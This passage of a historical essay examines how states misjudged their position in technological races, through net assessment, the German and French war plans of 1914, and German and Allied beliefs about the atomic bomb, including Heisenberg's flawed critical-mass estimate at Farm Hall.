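# Optimistic errors in assessing technological races, from 1914 to the American–Chinese AI lead

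## Net assessment and the three judgments it can get wrong

A technological race is a contest between states to be first with a new weapon or technology, or to stay ahead in one that both already have. The United States believed it was racing Germany to the atomic bomb, and it later raced the Soviet Union to build long-range missiles. Many American officials now describe the competition with China in artificial intelligence as a race too. A government in a race has to judge how far ahead or behind it is, using poor information about its rival and often, less obviously, about itself. Some of these judgments have been much too hopeful and others much too fearful.

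Net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of two rivals over time. Ordinary intelligence describes only the other side, for example by reporting that it has 200 missiles. To judge whether those missiles matter, an analyst has to compare them with the home country's missiles, estimate how many on each side would work, and consider what each side would try to do with them. This work tends not to belong to any one institution, because intelligence agencies study foreign countries, while the armed services hold the figures on their own forces and have budgets to defend.

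The Department of Defense directive *Director of Net Assessment* (2009) defined net assessment as a comparative analysis of the military, technological, political and economic factors that govern "the relative military capability of nations". It made the director responsible for finding problems and opportunities that deserved senior officials' attention. The provisions on access to information matter most here, because nobody can do the comparison without it. The director had to help maintain a library of foreign intelligence and data on American forces, and could obtain reports from the rest of the department. The 2009 definition may not be the latest, since the Pentagon reissued the directive in April 2020 as *Director of Net Assessment* (2020).

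Net assessment has no single method. A paper from USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, describes it by drawing on a 1990 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. In that description, analysts compare two or more sides, study twenty years or more of history for patterns of behaviour, and then look ahead. They may test their hypotheses with scenarios and war games, and they try to answer "what if" questions for people planning broad courses of action. The long history is useful because two decades of a rival's purchases can reveal habits that a count of this year's weapons would not show.

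### The Office of Net Assessment

President Nixon began the American programme on 29 March 1973 by ordering a series of national net assessments, starting with a paper of definitions. The order, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973), was addressed to the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence. Andrew Marshall, who had come to the Council's staff from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, was already managing the details. On the same day Marshall (1973), in *Program for National Net Assessment*, advised General Brent Scowcroft that the departments should not negotiate a definitive list of the first assessments, because that would limit the options of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. This was ordinary bureaucratic manoeuvring, but it can lead to errors, because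 whoever chooses the questions also decides which comparisons are left out.

Marshall became the Pentagon's first Director of Net Assessment in November 1973 and stayed until January 2015. He brought a view of the Soviet Union that he and his colleague Joseph Loftus had formed at RAND by studying long-term trends in Soviet military spending. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, Soviet planners had confounded American expectations by ordering only "skimpy" intercontinental forces and concentrating on shorter-range weapons, and American intelligence estimators admitted that they had trouble understanding why. James Schlesinger, another RAND analyst and later Secretary of Defense, thought the German invasion of 1941 had left the Soviets preoccupied with an attack from Western Europe. Loftus and Marshall likewise explained Soviet choices by history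 and by the habits of large organisations. A rival may therefore have different aims from those an assessor would have in its place.

Early net assessments were rough. A declassified memorandum from the Department of Defense (1974) comments on one that compared the American and Soviet navies. Its writer sympathised with the aim and thought the message "essentially correct", but called the measures "rather crude" and warned that a moderately sophisticated critic could partly discredit them. A comparison can evidently reach the right answer with poor measures, which is one reason to be careful about judging an assessment by its result.

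The office remained small. In an article for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, put it at about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. He credits it with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades, but he was arguing against the office's closure, and outsiders have trouble checking its record. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in the New York Times (2025), wrote that many of the studies were highly classified and that some went to "only one or two consumers".

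On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the office's "disestablishment". Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that his memorandum, which reporters obtained, reassigned all the staff and cancelled the related contracts, and that the Pentagon publicly promised a plan to rebuild the office. In October 2025, press reports said Hegseth was restoring it with a lower rank and a smaller budget. The Department of Defense (2026), in its August 2026 list of senior officials, still puts the directorship among former and disestablished posts and names no director after James Baker, whose tenure ended on the day of the order. That part of the list also includes posts that have lost rank, so the entry is consistent with the office having been restored at a lower rank but does not confirm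 it.

### Lead, rival and control

A state in a technological race makes three judgments that people often run together.

A government can misjudge the size of its lead by being wrong about either its own programme or its rival's. Even a perfect spy in the rival's laboratory would not help if the government's own engineers were late and had not told anyone.

Intelligence work has traditionally focused on judging the rival's capability. Underestimating it is an optimism error, meaning a judgment that one's lead, prospects or control is better than it is. Overestimating it is an alarm error, a judgment that the rival is stronger or closer than it is. Secrecy can cause either error, depending on whether the rival is hiding a success or a weakness. Bluffing causes only alarm errors, because it exaggerates what the rival can do. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in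 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a warning from Missy Cummings, an AI expert, that an adversary can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to copy something unachievable. The article adds that software may be harder to verify than older military technology. Satellites that can photograph missile sites cannot show how well a trained model reasons.

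Unlike the other two judgments, control need not involve the rival. It concerns whether a new weapon or system will behave as its owner expects, and an owner who is too confident about this makes a control error. This can happen without any deception, because a new system may not yet have been run in the conditions that matter most. The 2009 definition allows for such questions, since it covers American weapons as well as foreign ones, but it does not single them out. An assessment can compare two arsenals in great detail while assuming that both will work as their designers intended.

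A control error can also make a state overestimate its lead. If having a capability means having a system that works as intended, a state whose system misbehaves does not yet have the capability, even if it has announced otherwise.

### Measuring the error

For the lead, the direction and size of a mistake follow from one subtraction:

error = estimated lead − true lead

A positive error is optimism and a negative one is alarm. A state that is behind has a negative lead. If it is three years behind but believes it is one year behind, its error is −1 − (−3) = +2, so it is optimistic even though it knows it is behind.

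Suppose two states are working towards the same capability. The lead is the number of years by which one reaches it before the other.

| | Leader reaches it | Rival reaches it | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's estimate | year 6 | year 11 | 5 years |
| Rival's estimate | year 5 | year 9 | 4 years |
| What happened | year 7 | year 9 | 2 years |

The leader expected a lead of five years, but its actual lead was two, an error of +3 years. Two of those years came from thinking the rival was slower than it was, and one from thinking its own programme was faster than it was. An intelligence agency that looked only at the rival would have accounted for two-thirds of the mistake. The two errors can also cancel out. If both programmes had finished two years later than the leader expected, in years 8 and 13, its estimate of a five-year lead would have been correct even though it had both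 completion dates wrong.

The rival in this example believed that it was four years behind when it was two years behind. Its error is −4 − (−2) = −2, which is alarm. So both sides erred at once and in opposite directions. Nothing forces the two mistakes to match, because the two governments work from different evidence. Each sees its own delays and shortages from the inside and may miss the other's, which encourages alarm, while a successful secret programme on the other side encourages optimism. (Psychologists and political scientists have also proposed general reasons for overconfidence.)

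The two sides' errors add up to the sum of their estimated leads, because one side's lead is the other's deficit and the true lead cancels out. Here +3 and −2 make +1, as do +5 and −4. If both governments believe they are ahead, the sum is positive and at least one of them must be optimistic. An observer can know this without knowing who is really ahead. If both believe they are behind, at least one is alarmed. The rule holds only where both sides are measuring the same thing. Two governments that each claim to lead in AI could both be right if one counts its best models and the other counts factories that use them.

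A state can be optimistic about its present position and pessimistic about its future one, because the first judgment depends on where the two programmes stand and the second on how fast each is moving. Suppose the true lead is two years and will still be two years in five years' time. A government that puts its present lead at four years, and expects to be one year behind by then, has an error of +2 about the present and −3 about the future. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but they are dangerous because the first makes action look feasible and the second makes it look urgent. A government with the opposite pair of errors would see good reason to wait. Any description of a government as optimistic should therefore give both the date of the estimate and the date to which it refers.

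The subtraction does not apply neatly to control, because control is not naturally measured in years. The same sign convention works where the owner made a checkable prediction, such as a failure rate or the size of an explosion. In other cases, one can usually establish at most the direction of the error.

### Establishing an error afterwards

To show that a government misjudged a race, a historian needs an estimate written before the event. Recollections are a poor substitute because people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it. The best available American documents are the National Intelligence Estimates, which contain the intelligence agencies' agreed judgments and note dissents. Full net assessments would be better, but many are secret. Much of the evidence about past races therefore consists of war plans, intelligence papers and letters, from which historians have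 to reconstruct the comparison leaders were making.

The wording of the estimate also matters, because a single outcome can refute a flat prediction but not a probability. If analysts gave the rival a one-in-five chance of succeeding early and it did, they may have been right about the odds. Testing such probabilities takes many outcomes.

Evidence of the outcome should come from the rival's own records, because a later estimate by the same agency may rely on the same sources and assumptions and repeat the original mistake. Rivals seldom open their archives quickly, so these records are mostly unavailable while a race is still in progress. Anyone who calls a current estimate optimistic is therefore predicting what the records will contain.

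Forecasts are also hard to test because they can change what happens. A government that fears falling behind may speed up and so never fall behind. Its forecast then looks like an alarm error, though it may have correctly described what would have happened otherwise. A forecast can also change what the rival does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American effort to build an atomic bomb gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal and so sped up the Soviet programme. Estimates of where the two sides stand on the day of writing mostly avoid this problem, so they are cleaner tests than predictions.

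The remaining check is whether the estimate was reasonable on the evidence then available, since even a proven error does not show that anyone reasoned badly. The American scientists who urged building an atomic bomb feared a German bomb that was not coming. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls those fears mistaken but judges the scientists "surely right" to have led the effort in 1942, given how little intelligence they had. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether their government could reasonably have obtained better intelligence, which the same article says might have reduced the need for the project. The missile gap, the American alarm of the late 1950s over Soviet rockets, is harder to excuse on these grounds because the Army and the Navy dissented at the time. Estimates can also be right by luck, though historians rarely study those.

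That last habit limits what any collection of famous errors can prove. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists chose the missile gap and the feared German bomb to warn against needless races, and both are alarm errors. A writer worried about complacency could pick as many cases of optimism. Neither selection would show how often assessments fail or which way they usually lean, since six failures might come from ten assessments or from six hundred. To find the rate, one would have to gather every estimate of a given kind, including those that were roughly correct, and score them all by the same rule.

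Failed cases can still show how a particular error came about, such as who held the missing fact or which assumption went unexamined. They are much weaker evidence about what causes such errors in general. Secrecy, for example, may appear in every failure, but it may be just as common in the assessments that proved correct, and studying more failures would not reveal that.

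## The plans for a short war in August 1914

The First World War opened with nearly every army attacking. Germany invaded Belgium and France, France attacked along the German frontier, and Russia advanced into both Germany and Austria-Hungary. By mid-September 1914, no army had won the quick, decisive victory it sought. Stig Förster's *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999) states that all these offensives had failed by then, which is slightly too sweeping, since the Russians were winning in Austrian Galicia.

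The powers misjudged how their rifles, guns and railways would perform when armies of a million men or more used them against each other. No secret weapon caused this error, since the powers had much the same equipment and each knew roughly how large the others' armies were.

### What the new weapons did

An infantryman attacking a trench had to cross several hundred metres of open ground. The defenders could fire at him the whole way with magazine rifles, and their smokeless powder made them hard to locate. A machine gun fired several hundred rounds a minute, so a few men could cover a wide front, and barbed wire delayed the attackers under the gun's fire. Quick-firing artillery absorbed its own recoil, so the crew did not have to push the gun back into place and aim again after each shot. The French 75-millimetre gun could fire fifteen or more shells a minute. Attackers could also use artillery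 to bombard a trench, but shells killed men in the open far more easily than men below ground.

Railways brought large armies to the frontier quickly, which helped whoever wanted to attack first. After that, railways mostly helped the defender. An advancing army left its own railheads behind and found the tracks ahead wrecked, so its soldiers had to walk. The defender could send reserves by train to wherever the front was about to break.

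Some officers argued that faster fire favoured the attacker. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) recounts a supposed proof by Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. The sums are correct, but they count bullets fired instead of hits. Suppose one shot in 200 hits a man in the open and one in 2,000 hits a man in a trench. At the slow rate, the attackers lose five men a minute and the defenders one; at the fast rate, they lose 50 and ten. The ratio of losses is the same, but the attackers need just as long to cross the ground. If that takes ten minutes, they lose about 50 men at the slow rate and about 500, a quarter of their force, at the fast one.

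Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, published a six-volume study in 1898 predicting that armies in a future war would dig in, that attacks on trenches would fail with enormous casualties, and that hunger, bankruptcy and revolution would decide the war instead of battle. This is a fair description of the Western Front from the end of 1914, and of how the Russian and German empires fell. But Bloch underestimated how long states could keep fighting. He thought a great war would ruin them so fast that it had become impossible as a rational policy, whereas governments borrowed, rationed and fought for more than four years. He expected agricultural Russia to stand the strain better than the industrial states, and Russia collapsed first. He also thought the stalemate would be more permanent than it was. By 1918 armies had learned to break trench lines with better artillery methods,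 new infantry tactics and tanks.

Officers also had a recent war to study. In 1904 and 1905 Russia and Japan fought in Manchuria with machine guns, wire and trenches, and Japan took about five months and suffered nearly 60,000 casualties capturing the fortress of Port Arthur. Yet the Japanese were the attackers, and they won. Oliver Stein writes in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that the Germans took great interest in the war and thought the Japanese victory confirmed their offensive doctrine. They also gave their field army much more heavy artillery for use against strong positions. According to the political scientist Jack Snyder in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984), General Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff until the end of 1905, saw the defender's new advantage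 and concluded that the attacker would have to try harder. The evidence was ambiguous. Attacks had succeeded, but with terrible casualties and against an army supplied by a single long railway, whereas a French army defending France would have dozens of lines behind it.

### The German timetable

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and its planners hoped to exploit Russia's slower mobilisation. Snyder reports that they expected Russia to need two months to deploy fully. In December 1905, Schlieffen therefore proposed in a memorandum for his successor that most of the German army go west first, pass round the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, and destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilisation. It would then turn east. That would leave about three weeks to move the armies across Germany before Russia was at full strength.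 Stein points out that nobody ever worked out the second half of the plan, and that Schlieffen was writing when defeat and revolution had left the Russian army unusually weak.

Helmuth von Moltke succeeded Schlieffen as chief of the General Staff in 1906. (His uncle of the same name, who had beaten Austria and France, appears below as the elder Moltke.) The younger Moltke assigned eight more divisions to defend Alsace-Lorraine and dropped the march through the Netherlands. Avoiding the Netherlands squeezed the German right wing into a narrow corridor, so it had to capture the Belgian fortress and railway junction of Liège almost at once.

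The Belgian part of the plan went fairly well. On 3 August Moltke still hoped that Belgium would come to terms, but it fought. Liège held out longer than the planners wanted but, in Van Evera's judgment, fell in time for the advance. Britain entered the war on 4 August. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had predicted in February that Britain would hesitate to act as France's "guardian angel", although the General Staff had included Britain in its planning since 1905.

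Russia attacked sooner than the German timetable allowed. Two Russian armies totalling about 500,000 men began invading East Prussia on 17 August, the sixteenth day of German mobilisation, against some 210,000 Germans. Moltke sent almost 47,000 men from the west to help, but they arrived after the Germans had destroyed one of the two armies at Tannenberg. Russia lost about 240,000 men in the whole campaign by its own medical reports, of whom about 168,000 were missing, and Germany lost about 43,000. The Russians were early partly because they attacked before they were ready. Even so, Germany had been too optimistic about how slowly they would move, and its intelligence had known since about 1910 that Russian mobilisation was getting faster. Moltke had strengthened the fortifications in East Prussia but kept the timetable.

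The plan's most damaging mistake was to assume that the French would stay where the Germans could surround them. Instead, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, retreated, moved troops by rail towards Paris and counter-attacked on the river Marne on 6 September. Snyder notes that Schlieffen's own war games had shown how a defender could use railways to defeat the plan this way. The German infantry was exhausted after weeks of marching, had too few divisions and had lost touch with its headquarters. It began to retreat on 9 September, the 39th day of a forty-day plan.

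### Plan XVII

France also planned to attack. Plan XVII, drawn up under Joffre between 1912 and 1914, set out how the army would mobilise and where it would assemble, but not how it would fight. Joffre later wrote that he had "no preconceived idea" beyond a determination to take the offensive with all his forces. *Août 1914*, published by the French military-history site Theatrum Belli, argues that the same deployment would have suited a more cautious strategy, in which the army waited until it knew the size and direction of the German move through Belgium and then counter-attacked in strength. General de Castelnau, Joffre's deputy, outlined a similar strategy in a note of about fifty pages.

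Joffre attacked in Lorraine in mid-August and in the Ardennes forest a week later. He expected the German centre in the Ardennes to be weak, because French intelligence doubted that Germany would put reserve divisions in the front line and so undercounted the German forces. From 21 to 23 August, the French lost 42,557 men there and the Germans 14,940. By the usual estimate, about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone across all the battlefields. Totals for the first month of the war vary with the records used. A common figure is 329,000 French killed, wounded and missing between 6 August and 5 September, and a lower one is about 260,000. 1914-1918-online's article on Joffre calls the offensives a complete failure but credits him with turning a retreating army round in time for the Marne.

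France and Germany were both too optimistic about their own attacks and about the enemy they faced. Political scientists treat this kind of mutual optimism, and the private information that can feed it, as a general cause of war. France's mistake did more harm in the opening battles, and it partly hid Germany's. Van Evera thinks the German plan nearly succeeded only because the French plan was "equally foolish", and that a French army on the defensive would have smashed the Germans at the frontier. Nobody can test that, but the casualties in the Ardennes make it plausible.

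### The fear of Russia in 1917

German officers knew many of their plan's weaknesses. Schlieffen and Moltke both worried about supplies, a shortage of troops and French redeployment by rail. In Snyder's account, these worries disappear from the later drafts, though no one had answered them. The staff accepted the plan because it thought every alternative, especially waiting, was worse.

In 1913 and 1914 Russia began the Great Programme, which would enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years. It was also building railways through Poland towards the German border. The German General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to defeat. Jagow, the German foreign secretary, recalled after the war that Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had asked him in May 1914 for a policy that would provoke war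 soon. Jagow's telegram of 18 July 1914 gives this recollection some support. He wrote that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by numbers, and that Germany should not shirk a war if one came.

Van Evera calls this a "window", a period when a state believes it can still fight on acceptable terms but expects to be at a rival's mercy afterwards. This reasoning can make a poor plan attractive, because the plan only has to look better than the expected future. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, said in 1918 that the military had told him war was still possible "without being defeated" but would not be in two years. That assurance was much weaker than a promise of victory in six weeks. Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross (2014), in *The Schlieffen Plan*, quote Bethmann Hollweg's remark as a half-confession that left most of the blame with the soldiers.

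The argument depends heavily on a belief that war was coming anyway. Suppose a staff gives itself a 40 per cent chance of escaping defeat in 1914 and a 10 per cent chance in 1917. War now is clearly better than war later, but waiting might bring no war at all. If *q* is the chance of a war in 1917, then waiting avoids defeat with probability

(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 1 − 0.9*q*

This is below 0.4 only when *q* is greater than two-thirds. With these invented numbers, a staff that put the chance of a later war at one-half or less should have waited, however bad its prospects in 1917. Moltke had said in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the foreign ministry before Jagow, had admitted in 1910 that if Germany did not start a war, nobody else would. If he was right, Germany's largest mistake may have been an alarm error about Russian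 and French intentions, which the staff then combined with optimism about the campaign. The forecast of Russian strength in 1917 was never fairly tested, because the war brought on a revolution in Russia that year.

### The cult of the offensive

Two articles in the same 1984 issue of *International Security* explained why armies across Europe planned to attack when the weapons favoured defence. Van Evera described a "cult of the offensive" among officers, politicians and the public. British and French officers said that attacking raised morale, which would overcome firepower. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi granted that defence was the stronger form of fighting but maintained that attack was superior in the war as a whole. Van Evera argued that such beliefs made conquest look easy and security scarce, and magnified small differences in timing. A few days' lead in mobilising or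 a few extra army corps in 1917 can decide a country's fate if attackers usually win, but matter less if defences are strong.

Van Evera shows convincingly that talk of a short war was widespread, but public statements may not reflect private estimates. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, but a monarch might say that whatever his generals had told him. Army leagues and retired generals wanted bigger budgets, which may have influenced what they said. Some of the quotations are better evidence because they come from private reports. For example, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin wrote during the July crisis that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

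Snyder argued that offensive doctrine benefited armies in several ways. An attacker chooses the time and place and can plan in detail, while a defender has to improvise. Offensive plans promised short, cheap and decisive wars, which made the army look worth its cost, and they reduced the part that diplomats and politicians would play once fighting began. Officers trained to expect war also tended to prefer fighting it before the enemy grew stronger. An organisation could favour offensive plans without anyone lying, by examining attractive plans less severely than unattractive ones. German war games at the turn of the century had shown that a small force could stop a French attack. But when the German staff tested a main attack on Russia in a 1912 game, it added Dutch and Belgian troops to the enemy in the west and left too few Germans there to hold them, so the game showed the French breaking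 through.

France fits Snyder's explanation best, because its doctrine changed when the army's interests came under threat. Until about 1911 France planned a moderate counter-offensive. Republican politicians distrusted the officer corps, especially after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army convicted an innocent Jewish officer of treason. They cut conscription to two years. Most people agreed that short-service conscripts and reservists could defend but not attack, so officers who wanted longer service had good reason to insist on attacking. In 1911 General Michel, the commander-in-chief, proposed using reservists to hold a defensive line along the Belgian border, where the Germans attacked three years later. His opponents had him dismissed, Joffre replaced him, and France returned to three-year service in 1913. In Russia, one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another wanted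 to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian could overrule either group, so Russia attempted both attacks. Snyder argues that it had too few troops for either, though the attack on Austria-Hungary went much better.

The explanation is less complete for Germany. Germany lay between two enemies, so it had a strategic reason to beat one of them quickly, whatever its officers stood to gain. Snyder stresses the lack of civilian control over German planning, but Stein shows that the chancellor controlled the army's size and budget through the War Ministry, and that the government approved the operational plans. Civilian leaders had considerable power over the army but chose not to use it to influence how the army would fight.

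### Who expected a short war

Both articles assume that German leaders were largely mistaken about modern war. Historians had begun to doubt this by the 1990s. Förster (1995), in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*, treated the General Staff's short-war illusion as a myth. Herwig (2002), in *Germany and the short-war illusion*, took up the argument that leading officers had expected a long war. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, brought this argument to political scientists and went further, arguing that Germany's leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

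There is good evidence that both Moltkes doubted the next war would be short. The elder warned in 1890 that it might last seven years or thirty. He had beaten France quickly in 1870 by mobilising faster, but he saw that nobody could count on repeating this once everyone had railways. His nephew dropped the Netherlands from the invasion plan so that it could stay neutral and serve as a "windpipe" for imports during a British blockade, a precaution of little value in a six-week war. He also tried to build up long-term stocks. *Kriegsursachen und Kriegsausbruch 1914* (2020), a German account of the war's outbreak, concludes that on 1 August he knew the war would not end in victory by Christmas, and did not know how it would end. Lieber adds that some of the officers who best understood the likely cost were among the keenest to fight.

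Part of Lieber's case is shakier because it draws on Terence Zuber, a former American officer. Zuber argued in 1999 that Schlieffen's memorandum was a plea for a larger army, never a war plan, and that this was why it used units that did not exist. Many historians have rejected this, including Gerhard Gross, whose chapter "There Was a Schlieffen Plan", in the volume edited by Ehlert and colleagues, is based on new sources. The dispute matters less for 1914, when Moltke certainly sent most of his army west. Lieber's claim about German aims is also separate from his claim about the war's length, since an officer could expect a long war and still fight it out of fear of Russia.

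Many Germans did believe in a short war, including, according to Stein, Schlieffen, his pupils on the General Staff and officials at the War Ministry. Schlieffen argued in 1909 that a strategy of attrition was impossible when maintaining millions of soldiers cost billions. The ministry thought modern economies were so fragile that whoever lost the first battles would give up. These men concluded that a war had to be brief. Bloch had started from nearly the same mistaken premise, that industrial states could not bear a long war, but had concluded that they must not fight at all.

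Moltke planned for a quick victory but did not count on one. He appears to have thought that a long war was likely and that a fast offensive offered the best chance of avoiding it, or at least of starting it on good terms. This was a gamble rather than an illusion, though he may still have been too hopeful about the odds. A war plan shows outside observers what would have to happen for it to succeed, but it may reveal little about what the planners expect. Better evidence about modern war might have changed minds at the War Ministry, but Moltke already had much of that evidence and attacked anyway, because he feared that waiting until 1917 would be worse.

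Moltke, the chief of staff, expected a long war, but the War Ministry refused him the stockpiles of food and ammunition he wanted, and Germany went to war with supplies for a short one. Only the Kaiser had the job of reconciling the military, political and economic plans, and Stein describes him as overwhelmed by the role.

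## German and Allied beliefs about who led in building the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

For much of the Second World War, both Allied and German physicists believed that Germany was ahead in nuclear research. Fear of a German lead was a large part of why the Allies built an atomic bomb. The Germans kept believing they were ahead until 6 August 1945, when the BBC reported that an American atomic bomb had been dropped on Japan. The mistaken belief in a German lead was therefore an alarm error for the Allies and an optimism error for the Germans.

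In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Each split, or fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. This form is little more than 1 per cent lighter than the common one, so separating the two takes enormous plants. A bomb can also use plutonium, which is made in a reactor. Graphite or heavy water in the reactor slows the neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain the chain reaction, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium that chemists can extract.

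### The Allied programme

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. The letter contained little evidence of German work, only that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines and that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who worked at a Berlin institute, was the son of a senior official in the German Foreign Ministry. Einstein asked only for faster experiments and regular contact between physicists and the government.

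American work began slowly. As late as May 1941, an official American committee was still describing a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would not have worked. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, had already explained in a memorandum in March 1940 that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would cause a huge explosion. They badly underestimated how much uranium it would take, but the mistake helped by making the bomb look practicable. The British government set up the Maud Committee to examine the idea, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The date was about a year and a half too optimistic. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941, and the army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. The project cost about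 two billion dollars and employed some 485,000 people in all.

### The German programme

The German army started sooner than the Allies. In September 1939 its weapons office, Army Ordnance, took charge of the Uranium Club, a group of scientists whose leading theorist was the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) that by the end of 1941 the group had shown that a reactor was feasible, at almost exactly the same time as the British and Americans. The two sides were still level in the middle of 1942. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built an experimental pile in Leipzig that multiplied the neutrons fed into it, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago did the same a month or two later. A German who believed then that his country was slightly ahead in reactors would have been about right.

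The American programme then quickly outgrew the German one. The Leipzig pile contained 570 kilograms of uranium. Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942 with more than 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide and about 350 tonnes of graphite. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the German programme's entire wartime budget at roughly 10 million marks. At the 1940 exchange rate, the Americans spent about 500 times as much.

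Germany decided against a large programme early in 1942. In February a long report to Army Ordnance strongly recommended building a reactor and producing bomb material on an industrial scale, although it described a bomb as a distant prospect. That month Heisenberg also explained to senior officials how to obtain the material, in a talk reprinted in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995). But the German army had just failed to take Moscow and wanted research that would produce results during the war, so it handed the project over to civilian research bodies. Many accounts place the decision in June 1942, when the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also gives this date and attributes the decision to Hitler. Walker shows that Army Ordnance had made the decision on its own some months earlier.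 He suspects that Heisenberg later preferred the Speer version because it gave him a larger role.

The scientists kept working on a reactor. They used heavy water from occupied Norway because sufficiently pure graphite seemed too expensive. After the war Heisenberg blamed this choice on a faulty measurement by his colleague Walther Bothe, but Walker found that Army Ordnance had known about the impurities in the graphite and had chosen sensibly. The scientists' last reactor, built in south-west Germany in the spring of 1945, had about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water and never sustained a chain reaction. Fermi's reactor had sustained one 29 months before Germany surrendered, so the American lead in reactors was at least that long. The lead in bombs can't be measured in months because Germany never began to build one.

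### Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* gives their reactions to the news from Hiroshima. The transcript is better evidence than most recollections because the men reacted within minutes and seem to have thought they were in private. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project since the end of 1943, warned the others not to admit in front of the British officers that they should have tried harder.

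Heisenberg said of the first report of the bomb that he did not believe "a word of the whole thing", and suggested that some amateur had bluffed the Americans. Hahn had thought a bomb was twenty years away. After the nine o'clock news they accepted that it was real and began to argue about whose fault it was that Germany had none. Even then, they still believed they were ahead in some of the work. The next day Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not yet control the energy. He took this to mean that the Allies had no reactor and would still find the German work valuable. The Americans had been running reactors since 1942 and had made plutonium in three very large ones.

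Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995) that the Germans had believed themselves far ahead. They had some excuse, since Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who questioned Heisenberg after his capture, had told him that the Americans were not working on nuclear weapons. But there had been clues for years. American journals published nothing on fission after June 1940, and that year an acquaintance wrote to Weizsäcker that he was separating isotopes at General Electric. According to Popp and colleagues, German intelligence apparently knew nothing of the huge American plants and showed no desire to find out.

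Heisenberg's recollections show the risk of relying on what people say they expected. On 6 August he recalled being asked about a year earlier whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and answering "No" with complete conviction. On 7 August he said he had told an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was "absolutely possible". He may have given both answers, but only the second made him look well informed.

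### The critical mass

To know whether a bomb is practicable, one has to know its critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. Heisenberg told Hahn on the night of 6 August that he had never worked it out, because he had not believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. He then improvised. If every fission releases two neutrons that each cause another fission, 80 generations give 2⁸⁰ fissions, or about 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. He assumed that a neutron travels 6 centimetres between fissions and sets off in a random direction each time. After *N* random steps of length *ℓ*, a wanderer is typically about *ℓ*√*N* from the start, so Heisenberg took the radius of the bomb to be

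6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

He said this would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry.

Heisenberg's larger mistake was in his method, which made the sphere big enough to hold a neutron's descendants for all 80 generations, although most of them do not have to stay inside. The reaction grows as long as each generation leaves, on average, more neutrons in the sphere than the one before. Neutrons escape through the surface but multiply throughout the volume, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of them, and the reaction can start to grow at a radius of very roughly one step. The Americans had separated about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August 1945, enough for a bomb.

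On 14 August, after about a week, Heisenberg gave his colleagues the outline of a proper calculation. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, argued in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb during the war, because he could not calculate the critical mass in 1945.

### The dispute over the transcripts

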